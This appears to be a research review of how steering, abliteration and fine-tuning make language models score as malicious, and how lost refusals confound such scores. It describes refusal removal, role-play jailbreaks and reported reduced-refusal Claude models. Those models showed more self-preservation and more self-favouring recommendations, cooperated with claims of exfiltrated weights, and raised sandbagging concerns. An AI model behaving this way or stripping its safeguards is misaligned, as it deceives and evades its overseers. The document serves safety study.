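The idea that persona matters more than refusal itself goes back to *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which varied the user's character rather than the model's in an experiment on Llama 2 13B. The test used 100 harmful requests that another model had rewritten to make the harm less obvious. Without steering, the model was willing to answer 39% of them. Subtracting a refusal vector raised this to 42%, while subtracting a vector for a selfish user instead raised it to 53%.

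This comparison is better evidence about the refusal vector than about personas. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built the vector from yes-or-no questions, such as whether "you" see fit to respond, and it was much weaker than the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published the same year. As a neutral control, they made a vector for a user who prefers coffee to tea. Adding it raised the rate to 45%, more than subtracting the refusal vector did. With only 100 requests, differences of a few points mean little, and 53% was the highest of 26 steering results.

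Their explanation of the effect is more useful. They copied activations from the steered model into a prompt that asked about the user's motives, to have the model describe how it interpreted the request. With the selfish vector subtracted, it interpreted requests charitably, describing one for misinformation as a fictional study meant to encourage critical thinking. On average, it also judged the user's motives more favorably than it did with the vector added.

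If the vector works this way, the model answers because it no longer recognizes the request as harmful. This can happen without a weaker tendency to refuse or a wish to harm. A judge that reads only the answers would find harmful content whichever of these three causes produced them.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found high cosines, unlike Zhong and Li. Their selfish vector had a cosine of 0.88 with refusal, and their vectors for power-seeking, anti-AI and lawbreaking users had cosines of about 0.75. They take this as a sign that geometry can predict a persona's effect. But they also found that vectors built to end in "Yes" resembled each other regardless of topic. In the early layers, even the vectors for refusing and fulfilling a request were very similar. Some of the 0.88 may therefore come from the shared "Yes", so a high cosine can also be misleading.

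### Control by steering and the model's own mechanism

Even if the compliant vector blocks refusal, it could do so through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B by tracing circuits, which are sets of connections between the model's components that produce a behaviour.

Steering seemed to match the natural refusal mechanism fairly well. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the refusal direction at layer 15. The model's leaning toward refusal, measured in log-odds at the end of the prompt, fell from 4.94 to −9.73. They then restored only one number for each prompt token, the amount of the refusal direction in its activations. The log-odds rose to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the drop. This shows that the direction can repair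 a particular kind of damage, but not that all natural refusal passes through it.

The result for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, was different. Steering against a sycophancy vector cut the judge's score from 80.2 to 38.7. To see how much of the model's ordinary sycophancy used the same vector, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred sycophantic answers under an instruction to be sycophantic and under the opposite instruction. They then copied activations from the second run into the first. Copying only the component along the vector removed 29.7% of the difference in preference, while copying everything except that component removed 48.5%. So although steering against the vector greatly reduced sycophancy, the vector accounted for less than a third of the instructions' effect.

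This evidence covers only one model and two traits, and the sycophancy comparison scored stored answers rather than free writing. But the same design would work for the compliant vector. A researcher could use a system prompt to make a model stop refusing, replace only its component along the compliant vector with the value from a neutral prompt, and count how many refusals return. If few return, steering with the vector can switch refusals off, but the vector does little to explain why a model in character stops refusing.

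### Which comes first, the persona or the answer

The work so far concerns compliance, but *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* extends the causal claim to malice. It fine-tuned models on evil advice and then gave them harmful requests in a framing that suited an evil character. The attack success rate was 76% in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 1% or less for the same prompts before fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, successful jailbreaks strongly activated an evil direction, while direct requests that failed stayed near the baseline. The paper concludes that jailbreaks work by activating the evil character rather than through "superficial compliance effects".

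The measurement cannot support that last step. It averages activations over the whole response and compares harmful answers with refusals. Harmful text may well score high on an evil direction regardless of who wrote it or why, so the gap could result from answering rather than cause it. The prompts also differed, since only the successful ones used the evil framing. The paper calls this evidence correlational.

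Other results in the paper suggest that the evil character is less essential. Qwen models fine-tuned to invent facts also had an attack success rate of 81% when the framing suited that character. The evil model still refused some direct requests, so the evil character alone was not enough to stop it from refusing.

Taking the reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, would directly test which comes first. If persona controls refusal, the reading should predict which requests the model will answer, even among requests with the same framing. If harmful answers merely look evil, the readings for answered and refused requests should differ only once the model starts to write.

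It also helps to hold the text constant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for a different vector in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose, then inserted ready-made answers to 500 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts, with and without a prompt to be evil. The probe scored the harmless answers 4.52 points higher on average without the evil prompt, but scored the same harmful answers 1.15 points higher with it. A control that used another model's summary of the conversation showed no such reversal, so the text alone does not explain the persona's effect. However, the reversal did not appear in a larger Qwen model, and nobody seems to have run this test on the evil direction.

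Zhong and Li's clearest evidence that harmful compliance is separate from malice comes from steering with the same vector. It raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. But without a persona prompt, the evil rating of the model's open-ended answers stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength, so the model was no more inclined to volunteer harm.

With the evil prompt in place, the same steering raised the rating from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions about the model itself. Gilg and colleagues describe these questions as leaving nothing to refuse, but the model could still refuse the instruction to be evil. In one of their transcripts, the unsteered model was asked what makes a meaningful life, and it refused to play a sadist and recommended empathy. The steered model praised betrayal and screams. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model no longer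 declining the role.

At one steering strength, harmful compliance reached 95% with the evil prompt and 45% without it. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the rise in compliance follows from the shift in persona. The evil prompt evidently increases compliance, but the 45% came with no measurable rise in evil, so a shift toward an evil persona can't be necessary for that part.

Experiments that hold the persona in place have mixed results. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker engaged in insider trading, and it gave harmful information. When they kept its activations from moving too far from the default assistant's, it still took the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This favours the view that persona controls refusal, but it is only one conversation, and the restriction might also have preserved refusal directly.

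*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that in Falcon-Mamba, a non-transformer language model, requests wrapped in role-play still succeeded 79.5% of the time after the role-play direction was removed. Strengthening refusal alone brought the success rate to 38.0%, and doing both brought it to 17.5%. Removing the role-play direction was therefore not enough to make the model refuse, although it helped once refusal was stronger. The role-play direction pointed away from the refusal direction in the non-transformer models and toward it in the transformers. Yet role-play got past refusal 86% of the time in Mistral-7B, a transformer, so even the sign of the cosine between the two directions was a poor guide to whether role-play would lower refusal.

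Persona probably affects refusal in some models, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and a model can refuse less without any visible change of character. A low cosine similarity between an evil vector and the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that the vector leaves refusal intact. Researchers have to count refusals while steering with the vector, both on plainly harmful requests and on the trait test's own questions. If refusals fall further than they do with random vectors, a higher evil score on questions the model used to refuse is only weak evidence of malice.

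## Questionnaires and scenarios that leave nothing to refuse

Researchers can avoid much of the refusal problem by asking only questions that the model normally answers. They might have it rate a statement about itself from 1 to 5, or choose between ways of handling a dispute at work. If the model answers every item both before and after steering, the refusal rate r in S = (1 − r) × m is zero both times, so a drop in refusals can't directly raise the score.

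Steering that weakens refusal might still indirectly raise the rate of malicious answers when a model can't decline the question. Refusal training may have taught the model to reject malicious options as well as to decline requests. Weakening refusal could then make those options more acceptable to the model, even though no refusal appears in the data.

### Finding questions that models will answer

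Language models often refuse to answer questionnaires written for people. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements that people rate from 1 to 5, covering Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave it to eight language models, which refused 45.7% of the items when they could answer freely and 27.7% in a multiple-choice format. Refusal rates also depended on the wording of the instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 96.3% of the items under one template and 29.6% under another.

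Some of these refusals had little to do with safety. When asked whether it could be mean to others, one model replied that an AI has no personal experiences or emotions. Joad and colleagues found that models still give many refusals of this kind after researchers remove the safety refusal direction.

Lee and colleagues built a test called TRAIT to get around this. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 everyday requests for advice, each with four possible replies, two that show the trait and two that don't. On the Dark Triad questions, refusals fell to 3.3% with free answers and 0.0% with multiple choice. Choosing callous advice is closer to volunteered malice than to harmful compliance, because the user asked for nothing harmful. But it is weaker evidence than a cruel answer the model wrote itself, because the model only picked a reply that the test provided.

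To score traits, Lee and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer letters and counted the most likely letter as its answer. This method gives every model a score, even one that would have refused if it had been free to write. It is therefore worth also collecting written answers and counting the refusals, as Lee and colleagues did separately.

### What else can move the score

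Retries can hide refusals. Many studies ask again when a model gives no usable answer, and mark the item as missing only if every attempt fails. If the model refuses each attempt independently with probability p, four retries leave the item blank with probability p⁵, so a refusal rate of 50% appears as about 3% missing answers. Discarding non-answers can also hide refusals. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, gave the Short Dark Triad to 12 models and dropped refusals along with malformed answers. For Phi-3.5 Mini, this left 14,180 of 45,900 expected ratings. They attribute the losses to formatting and parsing errors, but a score based on under a third of the answers is hard to interpret whatever the cause.

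A second problem is that random answers pull scores towards the middle of the scale. Two of the four options in TRAIT show the trait, so a model that picks at random scores 50 out of 100. Llama-2-7B, which has had no post-training, averaged 48.1 for psychopathy, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions averaged 12.7. Lee and colleagues see such drops as an effect of alignment training on personality, but the model without post-training may have been guessing. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, also without post-training, were well below chance at 11.9 and 16.9, and their instruction-tuned versions scored only 5 to 6 points lower. Random answers can also make steering look effective, because a disrupted model that starts to answer at random will score higher on any dark trait it used to reject.

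Agreement bias is the tendency to endorse a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in human surveys, and notes that earlier work on language models found no consistent pattern. The usual defence is to include reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait. Let F be a respondent's average rating of statements that express the trait, and R the average for statements that express its opposite. On a scale from 1 to 5, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, would separate the two influences like this:

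trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that gives 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

One study compared 56 models with about 21,000 people who had answered a 300-item personality inventory. People who agreed more with the statements for a trait agreed less with the opposite ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81. By this measure, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and only 9–16% of the variation between people. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

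The paper's title is too strong for steering research. The percentages describe differences between models in their default state, and do little to explain why one model's answers change under steering. The tests also covered general personality and attitudes to risk, not the Dark Triad. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) partly counters the paper's conclusion, as it found that repeated tests contain stable information about which model is answering. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is stable too, so stability alone doesn't show that a profile reflects traits.

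Reverse-keyed items do not correct for trained self-presentation. A model trained to sound kind will agree with the kind statements and disagree with the cruel ones, just as a kind model would. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how much such answers can shift. They had nine models each play 50 invented people and told them to answer either honestly or in a way that made the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted answers strongly towards the desirable ones. The shifts were much smaller when the models had to compare two statements that were about equally desirable.

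A malice test could apply this idea by pairing a cruel option with a cowardly or lazy one. Most existing tests pair it with a decent one, so one answer is clearly more socially desirable. On those tests, a vector that only weakened the model's tendency to choose the socially desirable answer would raise the malice score.

### Steering Llama towards the Dark Triad

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, made the most detailed attempt to steer a model on such tests. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the relevant features, they had the model respond to 140 statements from four questionnaires on dark traits. It responded to each in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then picked the three features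 that best distinguished the manipulative responses, which were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

They turned these features up and gave the model five tests:

- the Short Dark Triad
- a 36-item empathy questionnaire
- 12 workplace and social situations of their own, which produce the behaviour score
- 20 moral dilemmas, half of them "congruent", meaning that the harm serves too little purpose to be justified on any common moral view
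- a six-item game in which the model can mislead another player about payoffs

The behaviour score is still a kind of self-report, because the model was told it was taking a personality questionnaire and answered each of the 12 situations with a single digit from 1 to 5.

For comparison, they tried steering in reverse, steering with three features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic", and prompting the unsteered model to be deeply Machiavellian. The first four columns show averages on the 1–5 scale, and the last two show the share of dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm.

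| Condition | Behaviour | Short Dark Triad | Callousness | Caring | Harm, congruent | Harm, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 1.77 | 5.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Steering | 2.15 | 3.31 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 48% | 50% |
| Reverse steering | 1.33 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 5.00 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by keyword | 1.33 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 1.83 | 40% | 50% |

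Missing answers are unlikely to explain the rise in the first two columns. Berg and Lulla allowed four retries per item, which could hide some refusals, but in their preliminary runs the unsteered model answered all 12 situations and 26 of the 27 Short Dark Triad statements. Missing answers can distort a score, as another result from those runs shows. With five features turned up instead of three, the behaviour score reached 4.00, but the model had answered only 3 of the 12 items.

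Berg and Lulla used the preliminary runs to choose the number of features and the strength, based on the behaviour score and the Short Dark Triad. These are also two of their main outcomes, so their choice of settings partly favoured a rise on both. They tried only a few settings, and the later runs gave almost the same rise, so this probably didn't inflate the result much. The comparison with the keyword features is less fair, because they ran those features at a strength chosen to suit the others.

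The headline effect size, d = 10.62, is the rise in the behaviour score, 0.77, divided by a standard deviation of about 0.07. That standard deviation comes from asking the same model the same 12 questions five times. The value therefore shows that the result is repeatable, and it would grow if the model's answers varied less, even with the same rise. The human norms that Kratzke and colleagues compiled give a better sense of how large the change was. Psychopathy rose by about 2.2 standard deviations of human scores, Machiavellianism by 1.0 and narcissism by 0.7.

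### A trait, or less restraint

The best evidence that the trait changed is that the answers changed selectively. On a 1–5 scale, the model's willingness to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and its willingness to claim credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. Its willingness to let a useful misunderstanding stand rose from 2 to 3.6, and its willingness to retaliate after a public insult rose from 2 to 3.4. These four items account for about three quarters of the total rise. Two items about deception stayed at 1. A model that had started answering at random or agreeing with everything would not produce this pattern.

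The items' starting scores may explain part of the selectivity. The four items that moved most began at 2 and the deception items began at 1, so the model may have rejected deception more firmly. The same intervention could then move only the first group. Starting scores can't explain all of the selectivity, because one feature on its own raised an item about ignoring bullying from 1 to 2.

Berg and Lulla also point to the steered model's empathy ratings. People with dark traits tend to understand others' feelings without sharing them, and the model seemed to show the same pattern. Callousness rose by 1.96 points and enjoyment of others' suffering by 1.08, while its rating of its own ability to read emotions fell by only 0.42.

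This resemblance is weaker than it looks because the scores started at different distances from the midpoint of 3. The emotion-reading score fell from 3.92 to 3.50, which is 46% of the way to the midpoint. Caring moved 50% of the way, enjoyment of suffering 62%, and the behaviour score 48%. A general drift towards the middle would produce much of this pattern, and emotion reading would change least because it started closest. The questionnaire also records only what the model reports about itself, so it can't show that the ability to read emotions survived.

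Only callousness passed the midpoint. It can be checked for agreement bias because the caring and callous items are opposite halves of one scale. Under the formulas from Meyer and colleagues, steering lowers concern for others from 4.62 to 3.14 and raises agreement bias from 0.39 to 0.87. About three quarters of the rise in callousness therefore reflects less concern, and a quarter reflects more agreement. But the steered model is close to neutral, endorsing caring and callous statements almost equally. The Machiavellian prompt gives a concern score of 1.42, which is clearly callous. These figures are approximate because caring was already at the top of the scale before steering.

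The same check on the Short Dark Triad would require separate scores for the reverse-keyed statements and the rest. Only five of its 27 statements are reverse-keyed, so if steering made the model rate every statement one point higher, the average score would rise by (22 − 5)/27, or 0.63. The actual rise was 0.75. Drift to the midpoint can't explain all of it, because the average went from below the midpoint of 3 to above it, but a general tendency to agree could explain much of it.

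Other results suggest that steering mainly weakened the model's restraint. Two of the three features have labels that describe a lack of restraint, "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Used alone, they raised the behaviour score by 0.34 and 0.32, compared with 0.19 for "manipulation and control". The labels are rough guides, since a language model wrote them, but they fit disinhibition at least as well as malice. Berg and Lulla say that the three features together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which would suggest that they interact. But the separate effects they report add up to 0.85, more than the combined effect of 0.77.

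The dilemma results are even harder to reconcile with a trait. Turning the features down doubled harm endorsement in the congruent dilemmas, from 20% to 40%, when it should have reduced it if the features carried malice. The keyword features raised endorsement to 46% without changing the behaviour score. Even the Machiavellian prompt, which pushed most of the other scores close to their maximum, led to less endorsement than steering did. Perhaps any strong disturbance makes this model more willing to accept harm, as happened when *Persona Non Grata* steered a smaller Llama model towards opposite personalities. Steering random features at the same strength would have tested this, but Berg and Lulla report no such control.

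They also report no control for refusal. They could have counted how often the steered model refused harmful requests and measured how far the three features overlap with the refusal direction. Weakening refusal alone and repeating the five tests would be more informative. If that also raised the behaviour score from 1.38 to around 2, even answers to questions with nothing to refuse would depend on the mechanism behind refusal. If the score stayed near 1.38, the case for a trait would be much stronger.

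In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering shifted a model's multiple-choice answers about its personality, but not when the prompt described a character for the model to play. So a model that has a role in a product might respond differently from one answering a questionnaire.

### Whether safety training protected the model from deception

Berg and Lulla found no change in deception and suggest that safety training, which strongly emphasizes honesty, has made the model resistant to it. They conclude that exploitation and deception probably use separate pathways. Most of their support comes from a game in which the model knows the payoffs of two options and recommends one to another player.

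The game can't show that steering had no effect on deception, because the model's answers did not depend on the payoffs. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs between options A and B, the model still recommended B. The Machiavellian prompt, which explicitly told the model to manipulate people, did not change its answers either.

That leaves the two deception items in the behaviour test, one about letting a colleague take the blame and one about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. With the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 items averaged 4.83, or 58 points out of 60, so unless some answers were missing, both deception scores must have risen from 1 to at least 3. Because these scores can change, the finding that steering had no effect on them is a real result, though a small one.

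The result also depends on what counts as deception. Berg and Lulla class letting a useful misunderstanding stand as exploitation, and claiming credit for a team's work as grandiosity, but both involve leaving someone with a false belief. Steering increased both, and it made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Steering may have made the model less honest in general even if it still rejected a few lies that it had firmly rejected before.

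One could test the hardening idea by applying the same steering to a version of the model without safety training. If safety training protects against deception, the steering should increase both deception and exploitation in that version.

### Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning instead of steering. They trained seven models, including Llama-3.3-70B and several from OpenAI and Google, to give the darkest possible answers to existing questionnaires. The training sets ranged from 36 to about 140 items. Half the target answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

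The effects spread to tests that shared no items with the training data. Training on Machiavellian answers raised the Machiavellianism score on the Short Dark Triad from 2.73 to 4.22. Training on all three traits raised harm endorsement from 22.3% to 44.3% in the congruent dilemmas and from 49.6% to 71.9% in the other dilemmas. Guessing can't explain these results, because several scores moved well past the middle of the scale. Training on the opposite answers lowered the Short Dark Triad total from 2.73 to 1.89. These scores are stronger evidence of a coherent change of character than the results of the steering study.

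The change may not have been specific to the trained trait. Training on psychopathic answers raised the psychopathy score from 2.16 to 3.58, but training on Machiavellian answers raised it further, to 3.86. The models may have learned something like "answer as a bad person would". Lulla and colleagues also had to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because of the company's usage policies, and this may also have contributed to the result.

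This time, models trained on all three traits did become more deceptive, telling an average of 1.44 self-serving lies in three rounds, up from 1.03. But a model that guessed would tell 1.5. In the narcissistic models, lies rose to 1.62, while honest answers in three rounds where honesty helped the other player fell from 2.41 to 1.81, again towards 1.5. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow instructions less well and have overfitted to short answers. Some of the apparent dishonesty may therefore be confusion, which weakens the evidence against the idea that safety training has made deception hard to shift.

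The paper treats its results as related to emergent misalignment, but nearly all its tests require a number or a yes-or-no choice, much like the training data. The connection would be more convincing if the models also expressed malice unprompted in ordinary conversation.

### Absent or suppressed

A model that doesn't act out a trait may lack the trait, may have been trained to suppress it, or may be bad at playing the role. Lee and colleagues found that prompts that reliably raised other traits were less effective for psychopathy. GPT-4, told to be highly psychopathic, scored 37.3, 80.0 or 99.7 out of 100 depending on the prompt template. The same three templates gave scores between 98.5 and 99.1 for Machiavellianism. Lee and colleagues conjecture that alignment training blocks psychopathy in particular because it is closest to the harms that developers try to prevent.

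The 99.7 result shows that GPT-4 could recognise and choose the psychopathic answers almost every time, so the 37.3 result reflects resistance to one prompt, or a poor understanding of it. Someone who had tried only that prompt could have concluded that the model was incapable of the role.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested role-play with longer written scenes. Leading models played 800 fictional characters at four moral levels, and a language model graded how well each performance fitted the character. The average grade fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains. The models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and models with more of it did particularly badly.

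This explanation is plausible, but most of the drop in scores came before the villains. Scores fell by 0.43 between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, and by only another 0.09 between selfish characters and villains. If training mainly suppressed harmful content, the second drop should be the larger one. Training a model to be helpful may make selfishness hard to portray, even without training it to refuse. Villains also made up only 2.6% of characters in the collection from which the researchers drew their scenes. If they are similarly rare in training data, models will have had fewer examples to learn from.

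As another argument for suppression, Lulla and colleagues point out that psychopathy rose more than the other traits in their fine-tuned models. They speculate that safety training had held it down the most, and note that it also started lowest, at 2.16. But the human average that Kratzke and colleagues give for psychopathy is also 2.16, so the models' starting point was ordinary for this questionnaire. The trait that started low compared with people was Machiavellianism, at 2.73 against 3.20.

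Eliciting a trait also doesn't show that the model already had it. The Machiavellian prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 4.83, far higher than steering did, but it instructed the model what kind of person to be. Fine-tuning on dark answers likewise teaches the model part of the trait it is supposed to reveal. To show that refusal training had been suppressing malice, a researcher would have to remove the refusals without suggesting a character, then test whether the model chose cruelty in situations that didn't call for it.

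## Comparing with a model whose refusals have been removed

Researchers can check a trait score directly by using a version of the language model that doesn't refuse. If a steering vector raises the score only by lowering refusals, this version should already have that higher score before steering.

The invented model from earlier gave malicious answers to 4 of 100 prompts before steering and 16 afterwards, while its refusals fell from 80 to 20. Suppose a researcher gives the same prompts to an unsteered version that answers everything. If about 20 of its answers are malicious, lost refusals are enough to explain the rise. If only 4 or 5 are malicious, and steering with the same vector raises the number to 16 or more, something other than lost refusals must explain the increase, because this version had none to lose.

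In effect, the researcher replaces the 80 refusals with another model's answers. From the transcripts alone, they could conclude only that the original model would have responded maliciously to between 4% and 84% of the prompts if it had answered them all. The comparison gives a single estimate, but only if the two models would otherwise behave alike, and every available version with refusals removed differs from the original in other ways too.

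### Base, helpful-only and abliterated models

A pretrained base model rarely refuses, but it also lacks a consistent assistant character and may not follow instructions, so comparing it with the finished chat model measures the effect of all post-training, not just refusal training. A base model can also have habits that post-training later removes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists misbehaviour learned in pretraining as one source of misalignment in finished models. If post-training has removed such a habit, the base model's score overstates what refusals were hiding in the chat model.

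A helpful-only model that follows instructions and was never trained to refuse is, in principle, the closest match. Outside researchers can rarely get one, though, and some models called helpful-only were trained to refuse and then trained further to refuse less. Anthropic makes this second kind, and its February 2026 risk report warns that even a small amount of fine-tuning can significantly change how well a model is aligned.

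Most outside researchers have to use the abliterated versions that people publish of many open-weight models. The edit stops the model from expressing its refusal direction. It is meant to change nothing else, but it often does. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the editing tool. An abliterated model may also keep some of its refusals, as Joad and colleagues found for questions that treat the model as a person.

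### Stock predictions with nothing to refuse

Mathematics scores measure ability, but for a trait test, it also matters whether the edit changes inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with predictions about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 18 weeks, it read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about each stock, then predicted whether the stock would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against its decision.

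Fafuła tested Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each, and asked each one every question five times, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

The two original models never refused, so a difference between an original model and its edited version has to come from the content of their answers. Weekly stock movements are also close to random, and none of the four models beat the market, so it is unlikely that one model predicted that more stocks would rise because it was better at the task.

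| Change after editing | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against the decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that sentence | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Share of calls with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

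The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for every figure in the table, but the rise in "up" calls is the best supported. Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data, and it held in 16 of the 18 weeks for each pair of models. "Up" calls rose even in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen, so the edited models were not just following a rising market. General damage from the edit is also an unlikely cause, since the edited Qwen followed the instructions exactly as well as the original did.

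The opposite changes in confidence, which Fafuła treats as the most surprising result, are less convincing. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01. The share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. Almost no calls from any of the four models met the registered cut-off of 0.45.

The word counts are also exploratory, because Fafuła had promised to finalize the word list before the run but did so only afterwards. The choice of list affects the results. If uncertainty words and concessions both count as doubt, the doubt count rises for Gemma and falls for Qwen.

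### Side effect or loosened caution

Fafuła concludes that the differences are purely side effects, since no refusals were hiding opinions that the edit could reveal. The absence of such refusals rules out their removal as the direct cause. But refusal training may also make models more cautious in ordinary answers, and the edit may have reduced that caution. Fafuła replies that reduced caution should make every model more confident, whereas Gemma became less confident. This reply relies heavily on a change of only 0.008. The main result, more optimism in both model families, is what one would expect if the edit reduced caution.

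The output format may also partly explain the lack of refusals, because the models had to fill in a fixed set of fields. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge that it usually refused. An instruction to answer with a single letter cut the estimated probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Stock calls are not hazardous, but a model that had learned to hedge about investments would have had little room to do so in the fixed fields.

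Whichever explanation is right, an abliterated model can differ from the original by several points on questions that both of them answer. A malice test may be less sensitive than this one, because a small shift in log-odds changes more answers when the choice is nearly even. The shift that raises a rate from 50% to 62% would raise a 2% rate of malicious answers only to about 3%. Fafuła suggests that the optimism may be part of a more general shift towards positivity or agreeableness, which could instead lower a malice score and hide the malice that removing the refusals was meant to expose.

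This evidence comes from one researcher, one task in Polish and one assigned role. The trait measured, optimism about shares, is not malicious. Both edited models came from the same supplier, whose exact method is not public. Fafuła did not test models edited along a random direction, so any change of similar size to the weights might cause the same shift.

Some independent evidence also points to side effects. The forum post *what does abliteration actually cost* reports that the same supplier's version of Qwen3.5-27B lost only 0.7 points on the knowledge test MMLU but 5.8 and 6.9 points on two forms of TruthfulQA. Wollschläger and colleagues saw TruthfulQA losses of that size in their own models, so the problem is probably not limited to one supplier.

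### Checking a community model before using it

Two technical errors nearly distorted Fafuła's results. The first was in a pilot that used quantised models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. The original and edited models had been compressed with different tools. Editing seemed to stop the model from stating low confidence, but with uncompressed weights, it made Gemma state low confidence more often. The pilot models also changed their call over five repeats of the same question in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% for the uncompressed models.

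The second error was in a chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model reads. The edited Gemma came with an older template, which wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and printed codes where line breaks belonged. Fafuła noticed the error by checking how many tokens each model had received. He threw away the whole run and repeated it with the original model's template.

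Anyone who compares an original model with a community edit can guard against such errors with a few checks:

- Run both models at the same numerical precision. If compression is unavoidable, use the same tool and settings for both.
- Compare the configuration, tokenizer and chat template files. A difference is not always a problem, since the two Qwen templates differed but produced identical prompts.
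- Compare the final text that each model receives, or at least its length in tokens, for every question.
- Use the same software and sampling settings for both.
- Confirm on some harmful requests that the original refuses and the edited model mostly doesn't. Fafuła used six, which is enough to catch swapped labels but not to estimate a refusal rate.
- Record first attempts separately from retries.

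These checks can't show what else the supplier did to the weights. Testing a second supplier's edit of the same model would help.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Developers can make a cleaner comparison because they have the original model, its reduced-refusal version and the training records. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed two reduced-refusal models. One was a Claude Opus model that it uses to test dangerous capabilities (the report gives the version as 4.5 in one place and 4.6 in another). The other was Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work. Anthropic assessed both with an automated audit, in which another model investigates the one under test.

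The Opus version hardly ever refused, even when its system prompt told it to. Its measures of self-preservation, deception, self-serving bias and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of recent Claude models.

Part of that rise looks like compliance, because the model was much more willing to cooperate with system prompts that said it had already smuggled out a copy of its own weights. Other parts are harder to explain that way. The model also argued for its own interests a little more and favoured itself more when recommending AI systems to users.

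Claude Gov cooperated with misuse significantly more often, sometimes in ways Anthropic had not intended, but showed little or no change in deception and sabotage. In both models, then, losing refusals greatly increased harmful compliance but produced little sign of unprompted malice. If that holds more widely, a large rise on a test of unprompted malice would be hard to attribute to lost refusals.

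The evidence is limited, however. Anthropic calls the assessments lightweight and gives no scores for them. Its main concern with the Opus version was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), and it did not set out to measure cruelty.

The training changed more than refusals. When the Opus version graded other models, it was much more lenient towards those that had cooperated with harmful requests, and it scored mildly or moderately worse on many measures of character. It also said less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic expects it still recognises tests about as well as before, but mentions them less because such remarks tend to accompany refusals. A researcher who relied on these remarks could wrongly conclude that the model had become less aware of being tested.

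### Revealed or created

If an abliterated model gives cruel answers that the original never gave, the edit may have revealed a disposition that refusals had masked, or it may have changed the model's dispositions.

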